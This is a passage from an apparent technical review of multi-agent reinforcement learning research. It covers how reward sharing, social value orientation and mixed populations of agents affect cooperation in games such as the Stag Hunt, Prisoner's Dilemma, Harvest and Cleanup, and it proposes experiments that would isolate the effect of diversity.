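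Results were more mixed in a simplified version of Agar.io, an online game in which cells grow by eating smaller ones. Two agents could cooperate to surround fleeing cells, but the larger agent could also eat its partner. In the standard setting, where an agent is penalised for losing mass, the best pair from the randomised stage had a fully shared reward and scored 3.8. Further training in the original game raised its score to 4.3.

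In a second setting, where an agent lost nothing by being eaten, removing the bonus for eating the partner helped more than adding concern for the partner. Without the bonus, a fully shared reward gave a score of 5.1, while selfish rewards gave 6.0, and further training from there reached 8.9. With a fully shared reward and the bonus left in, the smaller agent learned to wait in a corner for its partner to eat it.

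Reward randomisation requires the designer to control both agents during training and to change the game's rewards, while Peysakhovich and Lerer's method requires control of only one agent. The best approach probably depends on whether someone else controls the partner.

Gifting leaves the agents selfish but lets them give some of their reward to each other. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, object that making agents care about each other assumes a central authority that can force them to. They prove that in a game played once, no agent gives anything at equilibrium, since a gift only lowers the giver's reward. During training, however, an early gift can reduce the loss from hunting alone. This made agents more likely to end up hunting together in high-risk games, in their numerical analysis and in experiments.

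Designers can also change how agents treat risk. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, agents in a large population settle on the payoff-dominant equilibrium if they are sufficiently risk-seeking, and on the equilibrium with the best worst-case payoff if they are sufficiently risk-averse.

*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) reports a similar split in a Stag Hunt that unfolds over time. The least risk-averse agents earned a team return of about 60 and the most risk-averse about 20. But the hunters lost much of their return when their partner's behaviour was disturbed, while the foragers kept most of theirs. Prosocial agents that learn to hunt are presumably just as vulnerable, since they depend on their partner in the same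 way.

### Recent tests with one prosocial agent

*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent test of Peysakhovich and Lerer's idea. The agent never sees its partner's reward. It learns how valuable each situation is to itself, uses the same function to estimate the situation's value from its partner's position, and adds the two.

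In a repeated Stag Hunt where joint hunting pays 4 each, two selfish PPO agents reached a combined score of 4 out of a possible 8. An agent that also counted its partner's estimated return earned 2.9 when paired with a PPO agent, which earned 3.8. It did better than the selfish agents, which averaged 2 each, but worse than its partner, and its results varied widely. Some of the improvement may come from its different learning algorithm.

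In tests by Morri and colleagues, QMIX, which shares rewards fully by training a team on its total reward, failed to reach the best outcome in the Stag Hunt. Two of the new agents reached it quickly and stayed there. When their agent could switch to a hostile policy for a while after its partner stopped cooperating, it and a PPO partner reached a combined score of 8. That ability matters more in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where the agent without it earned 0.7 and its PPO partner earned 3.7.

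## Finding how much concern a social dilemma requires

In a Stag Hunt, concern for a partner helps agents reach an equilibrium that already exists. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, selfish players have no cooperative equilibrium, so agents need enough concern for each other to change each player's best response. A designer who knows the payoffs can calculate the smallest amount of concern that does this.

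### The threshold in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating with a partner who cooperates gives both players 3, which is worth 3 to the agent whatever its α. Defecting gives the agent 5 and the partner 0, which is worth 5(1−α), so cooperating is at least as good when α is 0.4 or more. If the partner defects, cooperating gives the agent 0 and the partner 5, which is worth 5α, while defecting is worth 1, so an α of 0.2 is enough.

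An agent with an α of 0.4 therefore never gains by defecting. This α corresponds to an angle of 33.7° and means that each player keeps 60% of its reward. At exactly 0.4 the agent is indifferent when its partner cooperates, so in practice α should be slightly higher.

The same calculation works for any payoffs. If defecting gains the agent G and costs the others L each on average, the agent prefers to cooperate when

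α > G/(G+L)

Against a cooperator, G is 2 and L is 3, which gives 0.4. Against a defector, G is 1 and L is 4, which gives 0.2. The designer needs the largest value across all the situations an agent could face.

Concern below the threshold can still change the game. With an α of 0.3, a player values defecting against a cooperator at 3.5, mutual cooperation at 3, cooperating against a defector at 1.5 and mutual defection at 1. This is a game of Chicken, and in its pure equilibria one player cooperates and the other defects. In the original payoffs, the pair then earns 5 in total instead of the 2 from mutual defection, but the defector receives all of it.

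Some games, such as the version of Chicken described at the start, have no such threshold, because the pair earns most when only one player gives way.

### Who shares with whom

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) apply this calculation to contracts between selfish players. Under a contract they call reward exchange, each player keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. The formula is the linear weight with α = 1−s, but here the players actually transfer rewards. A selfish player can have a reason to sign, because in the Prisoner's Dilemma above the contract would lead both players to cooperate and receive 3 each instead of 1. The contract requires a currency that all players value equally and some way to enforce the agreement.

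The symmetrical self-interest level is the largest s at which cooperating is dominant, meaning it is each player's best choice whatever the others do. The level is 0.6 in the Prisoner's Dilemma above. Willis and colleagues count a game as a social dilemma only if every additional act of cooperation raises the group's total reward. Cooperating is then always dominant when n players share all rewards equally (s = 1/n), so the level is at least 1/n.

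Players who share rewards equally may give away more than necessary. To show this, Willis and colleagues compare two three-player games. In both, a player gains 1 by defecting or provides a total benefit of 3 to others by cooperating. In one game, the other two players split this benefit equally, while in the other, the players form a circle and the next player gets all of it. The table shows what happens when player 1 stops cooperating.

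| Outcome | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cooperate, either game | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Player 1 defects, split benefit | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Player 1 defects, circle | 4 | 0 | 3 |

Under equal sharing, player 1 receives (1−s)/2 of each co-player's reward. Defecting adds s to player 1's total and subtracts 3(1−s)/2, because the co-players lose a total of 3 in both games. The two amounts are equal at s = 3/5, so the symmetrical level is 3/5 in both games.

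In the circle, half of each player's transfers do nothing to encourage cooperation. For example, player 3 gives player 1 a share of its reward, but player 1's choice has no effect on player 3. If each player instead transfers only to the player whose cooperation benefits it, player 2 can give player 1 a quarter of its reward. If player 1 then defects, it gains 3/4 of a point from its own reward and loses 3/4 of a point from its share of player 2's, because player 2 loses 3 points. Each player can therefore keep 3/4 of its reward.

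A reward transfer matrix describes such arrangements. The entry in row i and column j is the share of player i's reward that goes to player j, and each row adds up to 1. Here are the matrices for the two games:

| From / to | Split benefit: 1 | 2 | 3 | Circle: 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Player 2 | 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| Player 3 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 3/5 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

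The diagonal entries are the shares of their own rewards that players keep. The general self-interest level is the highest value that the smallest diagonal entry can have while cooperation remains dominant. It is 3/4 in the circle. In the split-benefit game it stays at 3/5. A defector there reduces each co-player's reward by 1.5, so cooperation is dominant only if its shares in their rewards add up to at least two thirds of the share it keeps of its own. The shares a player receives from the others total 1−s on average, so s can't exceed 3/5 however the players arrange the transfers.

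The difference between the two games grows with the number of players. With n players, the symmetrical level in both games is 3/(n+2), and no other matrix improves on it when everyone splits the benefit.

| Players | Equal sharing, either game | Best matrix in the circle |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 0.06 | 0.75 |

Willis and colleagues also consider a ring where a player's effect on others halves with each step of distance. As the ring grows, the general level falls only to 3/7, and players need to transfer rewards only to their two nearest neighbours. A designer who knows which agents affect each other can therefore use much less concern than a uniform α would require.

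### Computing the levels

The symmetrical level is 1 minus the largest value of G/(G+L) across all players and all combinations of the others' choices. Willis and colleagues find the general level with a linear program, which optimizes a linear quantity under linear constraints. The program maximizes the smallest diagonal entry while requiring that each row add up to 1 and that no player gain by defecting. In a three-player game with no regular pattern, the symmetrical level was 0.364 and the general level was 0.487.

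Each player has one constraint for every combination of the other players' choices, so there are 12 constraints with three players and about 1.1 million with 17. On a laptop, the program took 0.02 seconds for eight players and 86 seconds for 17. Each extra player roughly tripled the time.

A matrix can also assign players different roles. In one of their games, the group earns most when exactly two of three players cooperate. If the players each keep 3/5 of their own reward and share the rest equally, all three ways of choosing the two cooperators are equilibria, so the players still have to agree on one. An unequal matrix can make a particular choice of roles dominant, but the smallest share that a player keeps then falls to 3/11.

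The required levels of concern don't determine how to divide the gains. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where one player's payoffs are three times the other's, mutual cooperation gives them 9 and 3, but one contract that secures cooperation leaves each with 6. The richer player still gets more than the 3 it would get under mutual defection, but could reasonably ask for a larger share.

### The selfishness level

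*Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) introduced an earlier measure, which adds a multiple of the group's total payoff to each player's own payoff. The selfishness level is the smallest multiple at which some pure equilibrium gives the group its largest possible total. A higher selfishness level therefore means that players need more concern for others, the reverse of the self-interest level.

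Apt and Schäfer calculate the selfishness level by dividing a player's gain from leaving the best group outcome by the resulting fall in the group's total. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a player who defects against a cooperator gains 2 points and lowers the total from 6 to 5, so the level is 2. At that level, the player weights its own points by 3 and its partner's by 2, which is again an α of 0.4.

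The two measures can disagree because Apt and Schäfer require only that the best outcome be an equilibrium, while Willis and colleagues require cooperation to be dominant. The Stag Hunt has a selfishness level of 0 because joint hunting is already an equilibrium, but players who doubt each other may still forage. Willis and colleagues use the stricter requirement because players may face several equilibria or doubt that others will cooperate, which makes it safer but can call for more concern.

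Apt and Schäfer also find an infinite selfishness level for a commons game in which players choose how much to take. When the total payoff is at its maximum, a player who takes slightly more gains noticeably but barely lowers the total. The ratio of the player's gain to the loss in total payoff therefore has no upper limit, and any weighting short of full sharing leaves some temptation to take too much. In such a game a designer may have to accept an outcome close to the best.

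### When more concern makes the worst outcome worse

Making the best outcome an equilibrium doesn't remove bad equilibria, and concern for others can create new ones. The price of anarchy, which measures this risk, is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. A value of 1 means every equilibrium is as good as the best outcome.

In a congestion game, players choose resources, such as roads, that become slower as more players use them. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, study players who each minimise (1−β) times their own cost plus β times the total cost. The total includes the player's own cost, so β is the weight on another player's cost relative to its own. For delays that rise linearly with traffic, they restate a result from Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues (2010), in *The Impact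 of Altruism on the Efficiency of Atomic Congestion Games*, that the price of anarchy is (5+4β)/(2+β). It rises from 2.5 when players are selfish (β=0) to 3 when they all minimise the total (β=1).

A small example, adapted from one by Chen and colleagues, shows how this happens. Three drivers use three main roads and three side roads. A main road takes 3 minutes per driver on it, and a side road takes 2. Each driver can choose between two routes:

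| Driver | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Main A, side A | Main B, main C, side B |
| 2 | Main B, side B | Main C, main A, side C |
| 3 | Main C, side C | Main A, main B, side A |

If everyone goes direct, no two drivers share a road, and each trip takes 5 minutes, for a total of 15. If everyone takes the detour, each main road carries two drivers and each trip takes 14 minutes, for a total of 42.

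Suppose the drivers start on the detours. If driver 1 switches to the direct route, it shares main road A with both others and side road A with driver 3, so its trip takes 13 minutes, one minute less than the detour. A selfish driver therefore switches. The other two then gain by switching too, and all three end up on the direct route.

But driver 1's switch also adds 2 minutes to driver 3's trip, so the total rises from 42 to 43 minutes. A driver with a β above 0.5 therefore stays on the detour. If all three drivers have such a β, taking the detours is an equilibrium with 2.8 times the lowest possible total, although selfish drivers would have left it. The drivers would need to switch together to lower the total.

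Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2014) explain in *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy* that a player who cares about the others has more reasons not to move, so more outcomes are stable. Some of those outcomes are bad, but others are better than any equilibrium among selfish players. The best equilibrium therefore tends to improve as β rises, while the worst one deteriorates.

| β | Worst equilibrium, general linear congestion games | Best equilibrium, upper limit | Worst pure equilibrium when each player uses one resource |
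|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 1.33 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The last column is for games where every player can choose any single resource. Concern helps in these games only if the players don't choose at random. If they do, some equilibria still have close to twice the minimum cost, however much the players care about each other.

When each driver is too small to affect traffic alone, concern also helps if all drivers care equally. But adding altruists to a selfish population of these drivers can worsen congestion on some networks, as Hill and Brown (2024) note in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*. They therefore look for conditions that guarantee an improvement in networks built by joining roads end to end or side by side.

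These results don't contradict the self-interest levels, because the driving example fails the requirement that cooperation always help the group, since going direct raises the total when the other two take detours. A designer should check that requirement before relying on a calculated α.

### Estimating the level from trained agents

For games like Harvest and Cleanup, which have too many strategies to list, *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* estimates the symmetrical level by training agents at different values of s. Its method has three steps:

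1. Train selfish agents, starting with one and adding others until the group is complete.
2. Lower s in stages and continue training at each stage.
3. Choose the largest s whose collective return is not statistically worse than the best one measured.

Starting with selfish agents deliberately makes cooperation harder to reach. If agents that have learned to exploit a resource begin cooperating once they share enough reward, this suggests that they wouldn't get stuck in a selfish equilibrium from other starting points either.

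The experiments used three games from Melting Pot, a public suite of multi-agent environments, with five training runs per game and 18 million steps per stage. In Harvest, a single agent did better than any group. Groups of two to four still did well, but groups of five or more depleted the apples. The table gives the mean collective return around the point where seven agents began to cooperate.

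| Share kept (s) | Value of one co-player's point relative to own | Harvest | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 0.20 | 208 | |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 0.40 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 0.60 | 524 | 4,289 |
| 0.18 | 0.75 | | 4,313 |

The estimated level is between 0.29 and 0.33 in Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Cleanup. This means agents need an α of about 0.7 in Harvest and 0.75 in Cleanup. In a group of seven, an agent with that α values a co-player's apple at most about half as much as its own. At the end of the selfish stage in one Cleanup run, three agents cleaned at first, then left to pick apples and returned only when the apples ran out. After training with shared rewards, one of them cleaned full-time and got its reward from its share of the others' apples.

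The Harvest estimate has clearer support than the Cleanup one. In Harvest, the return nearly doubled between s = 0.33 and s = 0.29, and all five runs recovered. In Cleanup, the return was lower at s = 0.29 than at s = 0.25, with a p-value of 0.06. The experiment used a significance cut-off of 0.1, but with the more common 0.05, the estimate would have been 0.29. Noisy results also push the estimate upward, since the method accepts any s whose return is not significantly worse. A designer should repeat the runs near the boundary and look at the worst run as well as the mean.

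The best measured return may also be far below the best possible one. In Harvest, even with a full team reward, seven agents collected less than a single agent did alone. The estimate is therefore the level of concern needed to match the best result this training method found, and a better learning algorithm could change it.

The agents' earlier training also matters. Agents that had only played alone still learned to cooperate when put straight into a group with s slightly above the estimated level, but they learned more slowly. A designer who introduces concern from the beginning may need less of it than one who retrains selfish agents. In both games, agents earned higher returns with s at the estimated level than with the full team reward, which fits the credit assignment problem described earlier.

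The study varied the number of cooperators to check that the games were social dilemmas, much as Hughes and colleagues had. In Harvest, each extra cooperator raised the group's total, yet each agent earned more by being selfish. A designer can get a second estimate of the required α by applying the G/(G+L) formula to such measurements. But the estimate holds only for the policies tested, and a more skilful selfish policy could gain more from defecting and so require a higher α.

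The third game, Externality Mushrooms, shows that learned policies can make a game look like a social dilemma when it isn't one. Five agents can eat red mushrooms, which give a reward of 1 to the eater, or green ones, which give a reward of 2 shared among everyone. Selfish agents trained without the gradual increase in players ate almost only red ones and got little reward. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so eating green ones benefits even a selfish agent, which later gets a share when the others eat them. The agents didn't learn this because the benefit comes many steps later. With the gradual increase they did learn it, and sharing rewards then slightly lowered the group's return. Before adding concern to fix a poor result, a designer should check whether better training of selfish agents fixes it.

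## Choosing the mix of orientations in a population

The self-interest level gives every agent the same amount of concern for others. In games such as Chicken and Cleanup, however, a group earns most when its members do different things, so a uniform population is not always the natural choice. McKee and colleagues ran the main experiment on whether a population does better when its members differ in social value orientation.

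### The experiment: 92 populations per game

McKee and colleagues trained 92 populations of 30 agents in HarvestPatch and another 92 in Cleanup, drawing a new group of five agents for each episode. Every agent learned with the reward-angle penalty, and the populations differed in their agents' target angles.

- Twelve populations per game were homogeneous. In four of them every agent had a target of 0°, in four 45°, and in four 90°.
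- Eighty were heterogeneous. The researchers drew each agent's target from a normal distribution with one of five means (15° to 75°) and one of four standard deviations (5.6° to 11.3°), and trained four populations for each combination.

| Population | Mean SVO | HarvestPatch: collective return | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: collective return | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous | 0° | 587.6 | 0.90 | −9.9 | 0.16 |
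| Homogeneous | 45° | 665.9 | 0.97 | 1.1 | 0.54 |
| Homogeneous | 90° | 1552.7 | 0.29 | 563.8 | 0.41 |
| Heterogeneous | 15° | 553.4 | 0.90 | −0.1 | 0.34 |
| Heterogeneous | 30° | 658.7 | 0.94 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| Heterogeneous | 45° | 764.1 | 0.95 | 6.3 | 0.38 |
| Heterogeneous | 60° | 860.9 | 0.91 | 318.5 | 0.64 |
| Heterogeneous | 75° | 1167.9 | 0.76 | 1938.5 | 0.87 |

In HarvestPatch, the homogeneous altruists had the highest collective return. In Cleanup, the heterogeneous populations with a mean orientation of 75° earned more than three times as much as the altruists. Cleanup populations with a mean orientation of 45° or less grew almost no apples, and at 60° the standard deviation of the results (335) was larger than their average.

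The altruists' rewards were also very unequal. In HarvestPatch, a few agents ate most of the apples, and the equality score was only 0.29. Collective return doesn't show this inequality, so McKee and colleagues also compared the median return, which doesn't rise when only the top agents earn more. The median was higher in heterogeneous populations than in homogeneous ones, at 27.8 against 15.8 in HarvestPatch (p < 0.001) and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup (p = 0.020).

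These medians look far too small beside the collective returns. The heterogeneous populations in HarvestPatch had an average collective return of 801, which would be 160 for each of five players. The figures agree if the collective returns are totals for all 30 agents, since 801 divided by 30 is 26.7. In Cleanup, the same division gives 15.1, close to the reported 14.4. If the returns are totals for 30 agents, a selfish agent in HarvestPatch would have earned about 20 per episode, not the 118 that dividing by five gives.

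### How identical altruists become givers and takers

McKee and colleagues explain the inequality as a way of breaking a tie, since someone has to take the reward even when every agent wants the others to have it. Most agents in the 90° populations became givers, who did the prosocial work and ate little, and a few became takers. The givers kept to this role whoever else was in their group, much like the lazy agents that full reward sharing can produce.

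The split may start because of how the penalty is calculated. If five agents with a 90° target eat equally often, each observes a reward angle of 45°. An agent that stops eating while the others continue observes 90° and has no penalty. At the weight used in HarvestPatch (w = 0.2), this removes a penalty of 0.157 per step, equal to the reward from an apple every six or seven steps. An agent that was eating more slowly than that gets more reward by stopping.

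Suppose four agents have stopped eating and one continues. The others' mean reward is zero, so the fifth agent's reward angle is 0° whether it eats one apple or a hundred. Its penalty no longer depends on how much it eats, so it has no reason to leave any apple it can reach.

A target of 75° gives a weaker push towards this split. An agent that stops eating observes 90°, overshoots its target by 15° and is penalized. It does better by eating about a quarter as much as the others. The same would hold if all 30 agents had a target of exactly 75°, so the better equality scores at 75° could come from the less extreme target rather than the mix.

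### Which behaviours rose with SVO

To see how individual orientations affected behaviour, McKee and colleagues recorded 100 episodes of one high-performing heterogeneous population per game, with a mean orientation of 75° and a standard deviation of 7.5°. Rewards shifted further towards others for agents with higher target angles. Each extra degree in the target was associated with an increase in the observed angle of about 1.5 degrees in HarvestPatch and 2.1 in Cleanup.

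In HarvestPatch, agents with higher targets were less likely to eat the last apple in a patch. The researchers scored this restraint from 0 (taking the last apple from every patch on the first step) to 1 (never taking a last apple). A target ten degrees higher went with a score about 0.065 higher. Agents with higher targets also kept further away from the others, which spreads the harvesting across patches.

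In Cleanup, agents with a target orientation ten degrees higher cleaned about 17 more units of waste per episode. They also left for the river while more apples were still in sight, instead of waiting for the orchard to run out.

These correlations come from one population per game, and most agents in each population had targets between 60° and 90°. They are good evidence that a higher target produces more prosocial behaviour within that range, but they provide little evidence of how a selfish agent would behave in the same group.

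### Was it the diversity?

The comparison of medians is between all 80 heterogeneous populations and all 12 homogeneous ones. The two groups differ in average level of concern as well as in spread. The homogeneous group includes populations at 0°, 45° and 90° but none at 75°, where the heterogeneous populations did best.

The heterogeneous and homogeneous populations share only one mean orientation, 45°, and the advantage of diversity there is small. In HarvestPatch, the heterogeneous populations earned 764.1 and the homogeneous ones 665.9, a difference of about one and a half standard errors. In Cleanup, both earned almost nothing.

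Uniform preferences don't always lead to unequal rewards. In HarvestPatch, the homogeneous 45° populations had the highest equality score of all, 0.97. Only the homogeneous 90° populations, made up of altruists, had a very low score, and they pulled down the median reward across homogeneous populations. Rewards were nearly equal at 0° and 45°, so the median agents there should have earned about 20 and 22. The overall homogeneous median of 15.8 then implies that the median altruist earned only about 6, although the average altruist earned about 52.

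If diversity were responsible, populations with a wider spread of SVO should have done better. McKee and colleagues tested this with a regression on the mean and standard deviation of SVO. In HarvestPatch, a wider spread went with a higher median return when the mean was also high (interaction, p = 0.030). In Cleanup, where the heterogeneous populations had succeeded most strikingly, the interaction was not significant (p = 0.30). If there were no real effect, the chance of at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower in two such tests would be about 6%. The narrowest spread was 5.6°, so the regression included no uniform populations to compare with diverse ones of the same mean.

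Tuning the penalty weight at 90° was one flaw in the design, but it favoured the homogeneous altruists over diverse populations, so it probably doesn't explain the advantage of the 75° populations in Cleanup.

McKee and colleagues also concluded that heterogeneous populations learn more general policies. However, they measured generality by median return within the training population of 30 agents, so the result doesn't show how an agent would perform with partners it hadn't trained with.

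### Evolving the preferences

A designer who doesn't know the best mix in advance can let it evolve. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) gives each agent a small neural network that turns the recent rewards of all five players into an extra reward. The network's weights encode the agent's social preference. Within a lifetime, an agent learns a policy from its own reward plus this extra one. Over many lifetimes, the training program replaces the weights of less successful agents with copies of more successful agents' weights, adding small random changes.

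The researchers trained 50 agents on Cleanup and Harvest and varied who shared a preference and how groups formed.

| Social preference | How groups form | What selection rewards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | At random | Own return | About 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest |
| Each agent has its own | At random | Own return | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| Each agent has its own | Cooperators with cooperators | Own return | Very high in both |
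| All five players in an episode share one | At random | Group return for the preference, own return for the policy | About as high |

The preferences mostly evolved to be selfish when groups were random and selection used each agent's own return. An agent that cleans the river raises its partners' returns as well as its own, so a partner that cleans less gets a higher return, and the program copies that partner's weights instead. A population that starts out diverse can therefore still become selfish.

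Grouping cooperators together solves this, because the benefits of cooperation go to other cooperators. But it requires a reliable signal of who cooperates. The researchers ranked agents by how many steps they had spent cleaning or, in Harvest, by how far their return fell below the group's average. A designer can read such signals from a simulator, but agents from different developers may have no reliable equivalent.

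Sharing one preference within the group worked without any such signal and matched the score of the hand-designed inequity aversion of Hughes and colleagues. Since all five players had the same orientation, this is evidence that a group doesn't need a mix of orientations to solve these games. However, agents encountered different preferences from one episode to the next, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from variety over training.

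Different preferences evolved in the two games. In Cleanup, it was enough for agents to find others' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, the evolved networks were more complex, and Wang and colleagues suggest that agents also had to ensure that others weren't over-exploiting the apples. A mix that suits one game may therefore not suit another.

### Letting agents learn their roles

In *Learning Roles with Emergent Social Value Orientations*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) have each agent decide during training how much of its reward to keep and how much to pass on to every other agent. Each share is between 0 and 1, and the shares don't have to add up to 1. An agent adjusts them to raise its own extrinsic return, taking into account how learning from the shared reward changes the recipients' behaviour. An agent's role is the list of shares it receives.

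The designer also limits the number of roles by choosing a rank for the table of shares, which has one row per recipient. The rank is the number of independent patterns among the rows, and the method pushes the table towards the chosen value. With a rank of 1, all the rows are multiples of each other, so everyone has essentially the same role. With a rank of 2, every row is a mixture of two patterns, which suits a game like Cleanup, where some agents pick and others clean. Another term in the objective keeps roles stable by making them predictable from an agent's past behaviour.

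In a two-player version of Cleanup, one agent learned to clean and the other to pick, and the picker kept sharing its reward with the cleaner. In a ten-player version, over ten runs, the method earned about twice as much reward as LIO, in which agents learn to give each other incentives. LIO's agents kept changing roles. Adding the role mechanism to two other methods that learn sharing weights also improved their results.

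The designer has to choose the number of roles, and the choice matters. Ranks of 2, 3 and 4 worked well in the ten-player game. With a rank of 1, the agents all learned similar roles, and with a rank of 9, some behaved almost at random and did useless work.

McKee and colleagues treat agents with fixed roles as a training failure, while Li and colleagues aim for them. Both positions make sense in Cleanup, where a stable division of labour avoids wasted trips but can leave the cleaners with little extrinsic reward. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this may make fixed roles unfair, and suggest that changing roles may work better in tasks where the required roles change.

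A designer can also address unequal rewards without mixing orientations, by making every agent care about equality as well as about others' rewards. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* does this with the effective return

u = ((1−α)R^ρ + αR′^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where R is the agent's own return, R′ is the other agent's, and ρ controls the concern for equality. At ρ = 1 this is the linear weight. Suppose α = 0.5, and compare returns of 1 and 3 with returns of 2 and 2. The linear agent values both at 2. At ρ = −1, the unequal pair is worth only 1.5, so the agent prefers equal returns. In Cleanup and Harvest, agents trained this way earned more in total, and more equally, than selfish or inequity-averse agents. The formula works on expected future returns, so it avoids the problem that smoothed past rewards cause in Cleanup.

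### Mixed groups in work from 2025 and 2026

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) compares all-altruist, all-selfish and half-and-half groups. Ten agents harvest a shared stock, punish those who take too much, and sometimes copy better-off peers. The altruists have a lower harvest threshold, not a weight on others' rewards. In 100 runs per condition with simple rule-based agents, all-altruist groups lasted longest when the stock regrew slowly. When it regrew quickly, mixed groups did best, and altruists sometimes starved because they harvested too little.

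The researchers explain that a mixed group starts with more variety, so copying successful peers leads it to a good harvest level more efficiently. Results from agents controlled by language models fit this explanation. Those agents saw how their peers did but didn't copy strategies directly, and the mixed groups were not consistently best. With fast regrowth, the choice of language model accounted for 28% of the variation in survival time, while the share of altruists accounted for 2%.

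This experiment has the same gap as the one with SVO agents. A half-and-half group also has a moderate average, and a moderate harvest may be right for a fast-growing stock. To show that the mix helped, the researchers would need to compare it with a group in which everyone starts out moderate.

*Why Are We Moral?* (2025) lets selection act on the mix of orientations. It places eight language-model agents in a simulated society, two each of a universal type that helps anyone, a reciprocal type, a kin-focused type and a selfish type. When agents could see each other's types, the kin-focused type survived in six of eight runs and the universal type in four. When types were hidden, the universal type survived in all four runs. If hiding the types made no difference, a result at least this favourable to the universal type would occur about one time in seven, so the change may be due to chance.

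Mixed groups can also depend on their most prosocial members. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) gave language-model players different SVO angles in Port of Mars, a game in which players split their time between maintaining a shared settlement and gathering resources for themselves. A player at 60° spent seven blocks of time per round on maintenance, compared with three for a player at −15°. Settlements failed when the players with high angles invested less.

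Whether a few such members are enough depends on the game. *OpenSocialJax* put five different language models in one group and compared this mixed group with uniform groups, each made up of copies of one model. In the cleaning game, the mixed group collected more apples than every uniform group except that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. But Claude Opus 5.5 earned far less in the mixed group than among copies of itself, and the models that cleaned least gained the most. In the harvesting game, the mixed group stripped the orchard as quickly as uniform groups of the less restrained models did. A few agents can clean the river for everyone, but if only one agent leaves apples on the tree, the other four can still take them.

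### A comparison that would isolate diversity

To isolate the effect of diversity, researchers have to change the spread of a trait while keeping its average fixed. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) compares a population in which every agent had a learning rate of 0.2 with one in which the rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.39 and also averaged 0.2. The uniform population ended up always defecting. The varied one learned generous tit-for-tat, a strategy that answers cooperation with cooperation and sometimes forgives a defection, and its payoffs were close to the best possible. This shows that diversity alone can change the outcome, but it doesn't show that diversity in social preferences would.

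For social preferences, an equivalent experiment in HarvestPatch and Cleanup would have three conditions:

1. All 30 agents have a target of 75°.
2. Ten agents have a target of 60°, ten have 75° and ten have 90°, and each agent plays only with others that have the same target.
3. The population has the same targets as in the second condition, but groups form at random.

The average target is 75° in all three conditions. The second condition measures what agents with each of the three orientations earn when kept apart, so if agents earn more in the third, the gain comes from mixing them. A designer can compare the first condition with the third to decide whether to use a mixture or a single target.

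Fixed targets are better than random draws here. With a standard deviation of 11.3°, the average of 30 drawn targets varies by about 2° from one population to another. If the mean is 75°, about 9% of draws also fall above 90°, and cutting them off lowers the average.

The researchers should tune the penalty weight separately for each condition, then train new populations with the tuned weights. They also need a control, like the one described earlier, whose extra reward ignores the other agents.

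The experiment would need many more populations per condition than the four McKee and colleagues trained for each combination. The collective return of their 75° populations in Cleanup had a standard deviation of about 560. With that much variation, a test needs about 20 populations per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 500, roughly a quarter of the average. With four, the difference would have to be at least 1,100 for the same chance of detection.

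## Testing agents with partners they have not met

Most of the experiments described so far measured agents among the co-players they had trained with. An agent that has adapted to 29 particular partners may still do badly with a stranger, and the median return within the training population can't show this. Researchers can check for it with a zero-shot test, in which they stop all learning and pair the agent with co-players it has never met. Madhushani and colleagues used such tests to find out whether bots with different orientations make better training partners than selfish ones.

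### Training against frozen bots

The experiment had four steps:

1. Train a group of agents together, each with a different angle. The two-player games used −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°, and the five-player game Externality Mushrooms added 90°.
2. Freeze these agents so that they stop learning. They are now bots.
3. Train a new agent against the bots on its extrinsic reward alone, so that it learns a best response to the whole set.
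4. Freeze the new agent too, and test it with partners from outside the experiment.

The researchers ran the same procedure with bots trained only on their own reward, and they used three random seeds throughout. The agent tested with unfamiliar partners has no social preference and is scored on its own return, so exploiting a generous partner counts as a success.

The two-player games are versions of the Stag Hunt, Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma played on a map. Players collect green items, which stand for cooperation, and red items, which stand for defection. When one player hits the other with a beam, both receive a payoff based on the mix of items each is carrying. A player with three green items and one red one counts as cooperating with a probability of 75%. After the payoff, both inventories reset and the pair can interact again. In this Stag Hunt, a player gets 4 for hunting together,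 2 for foraging and 0 for hunting alone, so a selfish player should hunt if its partner is more than 50% likely to do so.

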